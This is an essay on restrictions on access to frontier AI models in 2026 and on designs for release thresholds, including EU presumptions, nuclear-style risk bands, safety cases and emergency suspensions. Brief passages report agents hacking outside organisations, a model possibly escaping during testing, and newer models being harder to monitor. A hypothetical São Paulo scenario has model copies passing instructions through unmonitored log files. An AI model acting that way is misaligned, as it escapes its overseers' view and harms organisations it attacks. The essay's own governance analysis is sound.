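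Ten days after the expansion, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was much broader than the Diffusion Rule, which had let a Kenyan engineer permanently employed by an American developer work with controlled weights without a separate licence. The June directive barred the same engineer from using her own employer's models. Rich countries also lost access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days.

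The ban was still in force when the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France in mid-June. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about unequal access, the policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026). The leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" (Reuters, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*). These could be countries or companies, according to a diplomatic source cited by The Jerusalem Post (2026). The newspaper also reported that the talks were mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

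Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. France worried about denying allies the tools to protect their energy, water and health networks. Kenya and Brazil, whose presidents attended the summit, could make the same argument, but neither is known to have gained a place in the scheme.

Lutnick partly lifted the ban on 26 June, still without published criteria. This restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 organisations, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Chatham House pointed out that all of them were American.

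| Scheme | Who was favoured | Lower-income countries known to be included |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, tier 1 | The United States and 18 partners | None |
| Glasswing expansion, 2 June | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | India |
| Mythos 5 list, 26 June | More than 100 American organisations | None |
| G7 "trusted partners" | Not settled in June | None |
| Fable 5, from 1 July | The public worldwide, where Anthropic offers its service | Many |

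General release did far more for lower-income countries than any partner list, because users did not have to persuade anyone that they were important. But access still depends on where a company chooses to operate. Mbaya (2026) reports in *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* that Claude was unavailable in the DRC until September 2026, and that some people used VPNs to get around the block. The country's digital ministry then announced that Claude and its API were available, following "official outreach" to Anthropic. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what had changed, so other governments could learn very little from the DRC's success.

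### A health-software company in Nairobi

A hypothetical company has 30 employees and $600,000 in yearly revenue. Its software holds the records of two million patients at Kenyan clinics, and it wants to use a hosted model with strong hacking abilities to find flaws in that software before attackers do. In this example, three governments or developers control access to such models in different ways. One uses a country list like the Diffusion Rule's, but applies it to hosted use as well as weights.

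| | Country list | Partner list chosen case by case | Published safety test open to any applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can know | The answer, as soon as the list is published | The general aims, but not what is good enough or when a decision will come | The requirements, pass mark, fee and deadline |
| What it must prove | Where it and its owners are based | That it is important and secure enough to be chosen | Its identity, a legitimate use, secure accounts and proper records of use |
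| What it can appeal | Perhaps a refused licence, but not Kenya's absence from the list | Usually nothing | A failed result, to someone who did not run the test |

The country list is the most predictable of these and the least useful to the company. The company knows immediately that it will be refused, and better security will not change that, though a change of owner might. Under the Diffusion Rule, a British company's subsidiary in Nairobi could have received controlled weights if it stored them securely, while a locally owned company with identical security would normally have been refused. Kenya's government could try to negotiate a better position, but that might take years. The rule had a second list for countries that gave the United States assurances, and being on it would have raised their chip allowance. That list is still blank in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement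 No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

A partner list at least gives the company some chance of access. It could write to the developer, describe the two million records and explain what a breach would do to patients. A thoughtful reviewer might admit it for reasons that no rule anticipated. But it would be competing with companies whose software protects 50 times as many people, and it might not know anyone at the developer. If it got no reply, it couldn't tell whether the developer had rejected it on importance or security, or had never read the letter.

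The company can prepare for an open test. If the test requires two-factor login and six months of usage records, the company can start collecting records today. If it fails, it can fix the problem and apply again. The United Arab Emirates, a high-income country, has part of such a system for American chips. Companies there can ask to join a list of approved recipients, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026). The US Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, and the Bureau of Industry and Security must tell the applicant within another five days. A deadline is useful to a small company even when the decision involves judgement.

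An open test can still exclude the company if it costs too much. Suppose the test costs $40,000 a year, or 6.7% of the company's revenue. If the company faces a 5% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $500,000, and the model halves that chance, access saves it $12,500 a year on average. The company would not pay $40,000 for the test even if it were certain to pass, but it would then pay $10,000. This calculation leaves out the harm to patients, who would benefit from the company's access without paying the fee. That benefit is a good reason for a government or the model's developer to subsidise small applicants.

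### The security case for restricting access

American officials have serious reasons to restrict access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sets out the reasons for the Diffusion Rule, warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Mythos made the warning about cyberattacks much more concrete. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

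A recipient can also pass a model on. BIS believed that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in less restricted countries to get chips, and it considered model weights an even greater risk because someone could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. A government without export controls might be unable to stop this. So a recipient's country affects the risk, even if the recipient is honest.

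That argument is strongest for weights, since the developer of a hosted model can still cut off a user. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 companies outside the favoured countries want access, and ten of them would misuse it or pass it on. A country ban stops all ten but also excludes 9,990 legitimate companies. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate companies admits about 9,490 legitimate companies and one of the ten.

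If access is worth $100,000 to each legitimate company, the test is better than a country list as long as the dangerous company would cause less than about $949 million of harm. That company could easily do more harm with a copy of the weights than with a hosted model, so the same government could reasonably use a country list for weights and an open test for hosted use. The calculation also assumes that the test catches nine out of ten dangerous applicants, which may be optimistic when the applicant is a front company for an intelligence service.

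Restricting access also creates security risks. Vice President JD Vance warned technology executives that models like Mythos could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants. Small banks and hospitals in Kenya usually have less money for security than those in the United States. The restrictions are widening the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else, according to Developments Today's *Defensive AI is advancing, but access is uneven*, which summarises reporting by Rest of World. Chatham House says that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves governments with less shared evidence for handling an international crisis.

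Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that is right, a restriction gives defenders time to repair their software, but only if they have the tools to do it. The company in Nairobi would have to wait without those tools and would then face the same attackers as everyone else.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

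A company that cannot get a closed model can download an open-weight one. The appeal of open-weight models became obvious in June, when Vota (2026) argued in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* for AI that runs on a worker's handset and "cannot be turned off by a directive in Washington".

Open-weight models have come close to the frontier on at least some tasks. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2 a day after the June ban, and researchers found that it could match Mythos at finding bugs, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Finding bugs is only part of an attack, so open-weight models may still be behind in other ways. For illustration, we can assume that they are three months behind the best closed models overall.

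A three-month lag hardly matters for summarising a patient's notes, but it could matter a great deal for security, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the company's older model missed. The company would also lose the developer's filters and monitoring, and would have to add its own before using a model to give medical advice.

A company that wants to run its own copy of a model also needs the hardware, a difficulty that *You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026) describes for health ministries. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the company rents eight at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour each, it pays about $11,700 a month, whether or not anyone uses the model. If a closed model costs one cent per request, running its own copy is cheaper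 only above about 1.17 million requests a month. A model with eight billion parameters takes up four gigabytes and could run on a good laptop, but it would be much less capable. The company could also pay a hosting firm to run the large model. It would then depend on that firm, though it could switch to another.

Release thresholds affect how good this fallback can be, because the same limit on risk can require a stricter capability threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If every country capped open-weight releases at today's capability level while closed models kept improving, a three-month lag behind closed models would grow to 15 months after a year. The United States could not impose such a cap alone, because Chinese companies also publish open-weight models. An American threshold that covered open weights would mostly push developers in lower-income countries towards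 Chinese models.

So far, American policy has largely left open weights unrestricted. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, recommended gathering evidence and comparing it with specified thresholds before changing the government's approach. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the official reason for exempting published weights from the Diffusion Rule, which was that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" allows for a change of policy as the models improve. Developers could plan for such a change much better if officials published the level of risk at which they would reconsider.

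Developers can also change what they publish. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* explains that open-weight models usually come with a licence and that their developers may withhold part of the training recipe. A company that has already downloaded a model can keep its copy, but it has no assurance that the next version will be open. Open weights therefore protect existing products better than business plans that depend on newer models.

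### What lower-income countries are asking for

Representatives of 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, presented the dialogue as a correction to a process in which countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of the rules and those most exposed to the consequences had the least say.

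Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc that includes most African, Asian and Latin American countries. It asked for technology transfer, financing, and help for universities and regulators. It predicted that the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology", meaning the ability to develop, adapt and govern AI as well as use it. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned about dependence on foreign AI trained on those countries' own data. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) argued that AI governance cannot be left to "a handful of large economies alone".

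A place on a partner list would meet only a small part of these demands. A Kenyan company could use a model, but on terms set by someone else, who could end the arrangement. According to CADE, civil society groups from developing countries went further and proposed a "CERN for AI", a shared public computing facility named after the European physics laboratory. This would help sellers as well as buyers, because sellers could train and test their own models with computing power that no release threshold can supply.

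Some governments also want to avoid depending on the United States or China. *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the country would not align itself with Washington or Beijing on AI. A trusted-partner scheme could make this position hard to keep, because officials might treat the use of Chinese models as a reason for distrust. A published test could set security requirements without making a country choose between the two.

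How a government makes a decision also affects who can object to it. BIS invited public comments on the Diffusion Rule for four months, so a ministry or company in Nairobi could read the rule and respond to it. However, the rule had already formally taken effect, which limited what comments could achieve. The G7 talks took place partly around a summit dinner, where only the guests could object.

The Group of 77 also asked for "policy space", or freedom for each country to make its own rules. This could be expensive for developers in its member countries. If the company in Nairobi developed a clinical model and ten countries each required a separate $40,000 test, it would spend two-thirds of its yearly revenue on testing. If the ten countries agreed to accept one another's results, the company could pay for a single test and each country could keep control of its own law.

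### What trade law adds

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements help sellers more than buyers. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a country that has opened a service sector to foreign companies must administer its general regulations there in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner". It must also decide on complete applications for any required authorisation within a reasonable time, and give foreign suppliers a way to have administrative decisions reviewed. These duties would help the company in Nairobi if it wanted to offer its clinical model abroad and an official held the model back without explanation. However, governments made many of their commitments in the 1990s and might dispute whether a commitment on computer services covers a frontier model.

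The agreement protects the same company much less as a buyer, because its commitments mostly protect foreign suppliers who want to enter a market. An American refusal to let Kenyans use an American model harms a foreign customer, not a foreign supplier. Chips are goods, and the WTO's rules on goods restrict export bans as well as import bans, so Kenya would have a stronger initial argument about chips than about API access.

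WTO members also have duties to help developing countries. Under the services agreement, richer members must set up contact points where suppliers from developing countries can get information about their markets, including the availability of technology. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods, requires members to advise developing countries, on request, about how their producers can access testing systems, and to take those countries' financial and trade needs into account when writing technical requirements. Lawyers disagree about whether downloaded software is a good, so this agreement may not apply to a model, but it is still a useful template. A government that requires a safety test could offer practice tests, advice and remote testing to applicants from poorer countries, without lowering the pass mark.

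The WTO agreements on goods and services both have a security exception. A member may take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could review whether such an emergency existed and whether the measure had a plausible connection to it. The United States has long maintained that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies.

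Under the panel's approach, the United States could probably defend a narrow control to keep Mythos from hostile military intelligence services. It would have more difficulty explaining why the same danger required a ban on a Kenyan clinic's software supplier. But a favourable ruling might not help Kenya much. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses a panel ruling can leave the case unresolved by appealing. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so Kenya would also have to decide whether access for one company in Nairobi was worth a dispute with the United States.

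## Designs that combine published thresholds with judgement

Four designs let a government publish a threshold and still allow someone to correct the result when the threshold misclassifies a model. The European Union already applies one of them, a rebuttable presumption, to AI models. Nuclear regulators have used another, bands of risk, for decades. The other two, safety cases and time-limited emergency powers, are still mostly proposals for frontier AI.

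| Design | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement | Who judges | How an error is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | A compute threshold, and the duties above it | Whether a model is more or less dangerous than its compute suggests | The European Commission | The developer contests the classification, or the Commission designates a model below the threshold |
| Bands of risk | An upper and a lower limit on risk | Whether more safeguards are worth their cost between the limits | The operator, then the regulator and the courts | A new risk estimate puts the activity in another band or justifies another safeguard |
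| Safety case | The claims a developer has to support | Whether the evidence supports them | Independent reviewers | Evidence that contradicts the case reopens it |
| Emergency power | Who may act, on what grounds and for how long | Whether a danger justifies a suspension | An official, then a court | The suspension expires, or a court ends it |

### A presumption that developers can contest

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, because the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated".

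*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), an unofficial guide, lists benchmark results and scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training) as examples of suitable evidence for a challenge. The developer must carry out its duties while it waits for the European Commission's decision. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end when the developer is told. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak challenge does not delay them.

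Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide a challenge, and the length of the wait can determine whether a challenge is worth making. Suppose a challenge costs €150,000 to prepare and has a 40% chance of success, the duties cost €50,000 a month, and the model will be on sale for 18 months. If the Commission decides in three months, winning saves €750,000, so the challenge is worth €300,000 on average, more than it costs to prepare. If the decision takes a year, winning saves only €300,000, so the challenge is worth €120,000 on average and complying is cheaper.

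The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold but should be covered. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It considers factors such as the training data and the number of users, and has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months, but that may be a large part of a model's commercial life.

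Designation also helps with models whose developers have undercounted the training compute. The guidelines require compute estimates to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The Commission has mostly asked questions since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Uuk (2026) reported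 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

No designation of a model below the threshold appears to be public. Neither does any decision on a developer's challenge, so nobody outside the Commission can yet tell how much evidence a successful challenge needs.

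In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups criticise the design because the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. The groups want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that test results do not reveal the decisions behind them, such as when a company stopped testing. She proposes a public list of such decisions for companies to disclose, without dictating how they make them.

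Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering its model there, unless the model qualifies for an open-source exemption.

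### Risk limits with judgement between them

Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out its "tolerability of risk" approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other workplaces. When a risk falls between the approach's upper and lower limits, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. It defined them relative to the risks people already face, and its staff later converted them into approximate probabilities.

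| Risk | Limit or goal per year |
|---|---|
| Britain: death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
| Britain: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain: death of a worker or member of the public | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Britain: one accident that kills 50 or more people | Unacceptable above 1 in 5,000 |
| United States: prompt death of someone near a plant from a reactor accident | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million |
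| United States: death from cancer near a plant, caused by its operation | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer, or about 1 in 500,000 |

The American figures are goals that help the commission decide whether its regulations are strict enough, and a plant does not lose its licence for missing one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats this as an unusual case of regulators using risk thresholds indirectly, to choose safety measures. It advises AI companies to use risk thresholds in a similarly indirect way, to set capability thresholds.

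The British approach relies more on judgement about individual sites. The operator first decides which safeguards are worth their cost, and the regulator can disagree. If the dispute goes to a criminal trial, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This burden of proof is valuable because a company that never looked for a better safeguard will find it hard to prove that none existed.

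AI lacks several conditions that make these numbers usable. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown because it usually takes several smaller failures, such as a stuck valve and a pump that does not start, and they have records of how often each happens. Nobody has such records for the parts of a neural network. A reactor also stays much the same for decades, while a developer may replace its model within months.

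The American goals also leave out sabotage, because the nuclear commission had no basis for measuring it. Many of the harms that AI release thresholds are meant to prevent come from deliberate attacks, so an AI regulator that copied the goals would have to start by working out how to measure the risk of such attacks.

Limits on the risk to each person also work differently when a product reaches a whole country. For a plant with 50,000 neighbours, a risk of one in a million a year means one death every 20 years on average. If a single AI model exposed all of Britain's roughly 69 million people to that risk, it would kill about 69 people a year. The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more would suit AI better, and California's SB 53 uses a similar number of deaths to define a catastrophe. But the accident limit applies to a single industrial site. If 12 developers each stayed just within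 it, they would together cause such an accident about once every 400 years, and somebody would have to decide whether that combined risk was acceptable.

Britain has not decided what level of risk from AI is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps. A duty to keep reducing risk could still be useful before anyone agrees on numerical limits, because a developer can often see that a cheap safeguard is worth adding without knowing exactly how dangerous its model is.

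### Safety cases and independent reviewers

In a safety case, the developer argues that its model is safe enough, and reviewers look for flaws in the argument. For example, a developer might support the claim that its model will not cause a successful attack on a hospital with three narrower claims: that its filters block nearly all requests for help with such attacks, that staff quickly close abusive accounts, and that the model does not attack systems on its own. Each claim needs evidence, and that evidence rests on assumptions, such as that the test prompts resemble what real attackers write. A reviewer who doubts this assumption can ask for better prompts without rejecting the rest of the safety case.

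This design suits a new technology because a developer can use a safeguard that no rule-writer had thought of. It also makes errors easier to correct. If a developer has written down that its argument depends on monitors catching most attacks, it is clear what to reconsider when the monitors fail.

Developers can also complete a safety case without properly testing whether their product is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after engineers had completed a safety case that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that the independent adviser had failed to challenge them properly. AI developers would be tempted to make the same assumption, and they would understand their product less well than aircraft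 engineers understand theirs. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

Much therefore depends on the reviewers and on who pays them. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. An AI auditor's work would be harder to recheck because AI risk is much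 harder to measure than pollution, but a regulator could easily copy the random assignment and central fund.

AI companies mostly choose their own outside testers, and under the White House accord six of them are to hire their own auditors. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for qualified third parties to assess models, and for the government to test true frontier models before release, on a mandatory basis. California's approach is less demanding. *Trust but Verify* describes it as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

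*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. They would model it on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would then work full-time at the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities, and check safeguards as staff built them. Hungary has suggested something similar for the EU, according to Martino Lena.

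Resident examiners would catch problems that visitors miss, such as a test that staff changed after seeing the result. They could also grow too sympathetic to people they see every day, which is why American nuclear regulators limit how long an inspector can stay at one plant. The proposal restricts examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions, which would reduce the opportunities for political pressure. But it does not say whether an examiner could stop a release or how a company could appeal, so it describes an inspection system more than a way of deciding on releases.

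### A temporary emergency power

Published thresholds, risk bands and safety cases all take time to change, but officials may have only hours to respond to a serious danger. The Center for American Progress therefore thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whichever legal power the government uses. Covering every legal power matters because the June 2026 controls on Anthropic relied on an export law that largely shuts out the courts.

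Londoño, at the Cato Institute, wants Congress to set up a regime limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and checks on the regulators. He does not propose an emergency power, but like the Center for American Progress, he would subject restrictions to outside scrutiny. He thinks the government should publish its reasons and let companies appeal. The two organisations disagree on most questions about regulation, so their agreement on outside scrutiny is fairly good evidence that support for such safeguards doesn't depend on how much regulation someone wants.

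An expiry date would probably protect a developer better than a congressional override. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has generally needed to pass a new law to reverse an executive action. The president can veto that law, and overriding the veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. With an expiry date, the restriction ends unless the government renews it.

How long a suspension should last depends on how quickly testing can show whether the danger is real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an alarm is real, and a week of testing would confirm a real danger 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model would cost $5 billion and each week of suspension costs $50 million. Another week is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 50 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 1.25%. That chance falls to about 2.2% if the first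 week of testing finds nothing, and to about 0.4% if the second week finds nothing either. The government should therefore suspend the model, renew the suspension once, and lift it after two weeks unless testing has confirmed the danger.

### The bills before Congress

Several American bills would give the government some of these powers, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

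| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Replace the current ad hoc approach with a regime set by Congress | House discussion draft, under consideration in July |
| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Deal with some of the risks and emergency restrictions that concern the Center for American Progress | Introduced by August |
| Bipartisan Senate draft | Impose a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Still under negotiation in mid-September |
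| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Set six principles for laws and executive action on frontier AI | Published in October, as an outline |

The Senate draft comes closest to giving the government power over releases. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described what appears to be the same bill as a draft still under negotiation. The draft would combine a duty of care, which is a general standard, with a power to stop a release. It would also override state laws, so a weak final version could leave the public with less protection than California and New York now provide.

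All of these bills have little time left, because any that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Cantwell's outline is therefore more important than it was in October, since she is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. President Trump could still veto whatever the new Congress passes.

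### An unforeseen danger the day before release

A hypothetical company in São Paulo has 40 employees and $4 million in yearly revenue. Using investors' money, it has rented $12.5 million worth of chips and trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which it will offer to customers in Europe and the United States through an API. The model's compute, test scores and estimated risk are all just below the published limits. On the evening before release, a tester runs 20 copies on one task and finds them passing instructions to each other in ordinary log files that the company does not monitor, a behaviour that no existing threshold covers.

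Under the European presumption, the release would probably go ahead. The company has no systemic-risk duties for a model below the compute threshold, so it would not have to report the finding. The Commission could designate the model if somebody alerted it, but not quickly, and designation would impose duties without automatically stopping the release. This design requires little of the company beforehand, mainly basic documentation and a European representative. A later designation could come as a shock, because the duties it brings were written with much larger developers in mind.

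Risk bands would give the company a reason to wait. Its estimate is just below the upper limit, so it must already adopt any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose that delaying for two weeks and extending the monitors to log files would cost $400,000, that an incident would do $500 million of harm, and that "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit. The company must then delay if the fix would lower the chance of an incident by more than about one in 3,750. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for a danger discovered that evening, so the company would struggle to justify going ahead. But the company would make the decision alone, and a regulator might examine that decision only after an accident. The delay would also cost a tenth of the company's yearly revenue, and British regulators do not accept inability to pay as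 a reason to do less.

A safety case would stop the release most clearly. The company would have claimed that it could monitor what the model was doing, and the tester has just shown that it cannot. The company would have to fix its argument and submit it for review again. But if each review cost $300,000, it would take 7.5% of the company's revenue. A regulator might therefore exempt developers below some threshold, and this model is below all of the thresholds. The November proposal would probably not cover the model either, because its examiners would work only at companies building the most advanced models. The proposal also does not explain how American examiners would oversee a developer in Brazil.

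An official with an emergency power could suspend American access to the model that night, even though it had crossed no threshold. A 14-day suspension might cost the company $300,000 in wages and lost sales. Challenging it in an American court might cost $500,000, so the company would do better to wait for it to expire. An expiry date and written reasons help companies of any size, but a right to sue mostly helps those the size of Anthropic.

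The official and the Commission can act only if somebody reports the finding. The AI Office has a confidential tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but an employee might not use it the night before a launch. A duty to report serious new evidence before release, whatever the model's size, would be more reliable and take a small company a few hours. It would matter most if the company planned to publish the model's weights, because a later suspension could not recall them.
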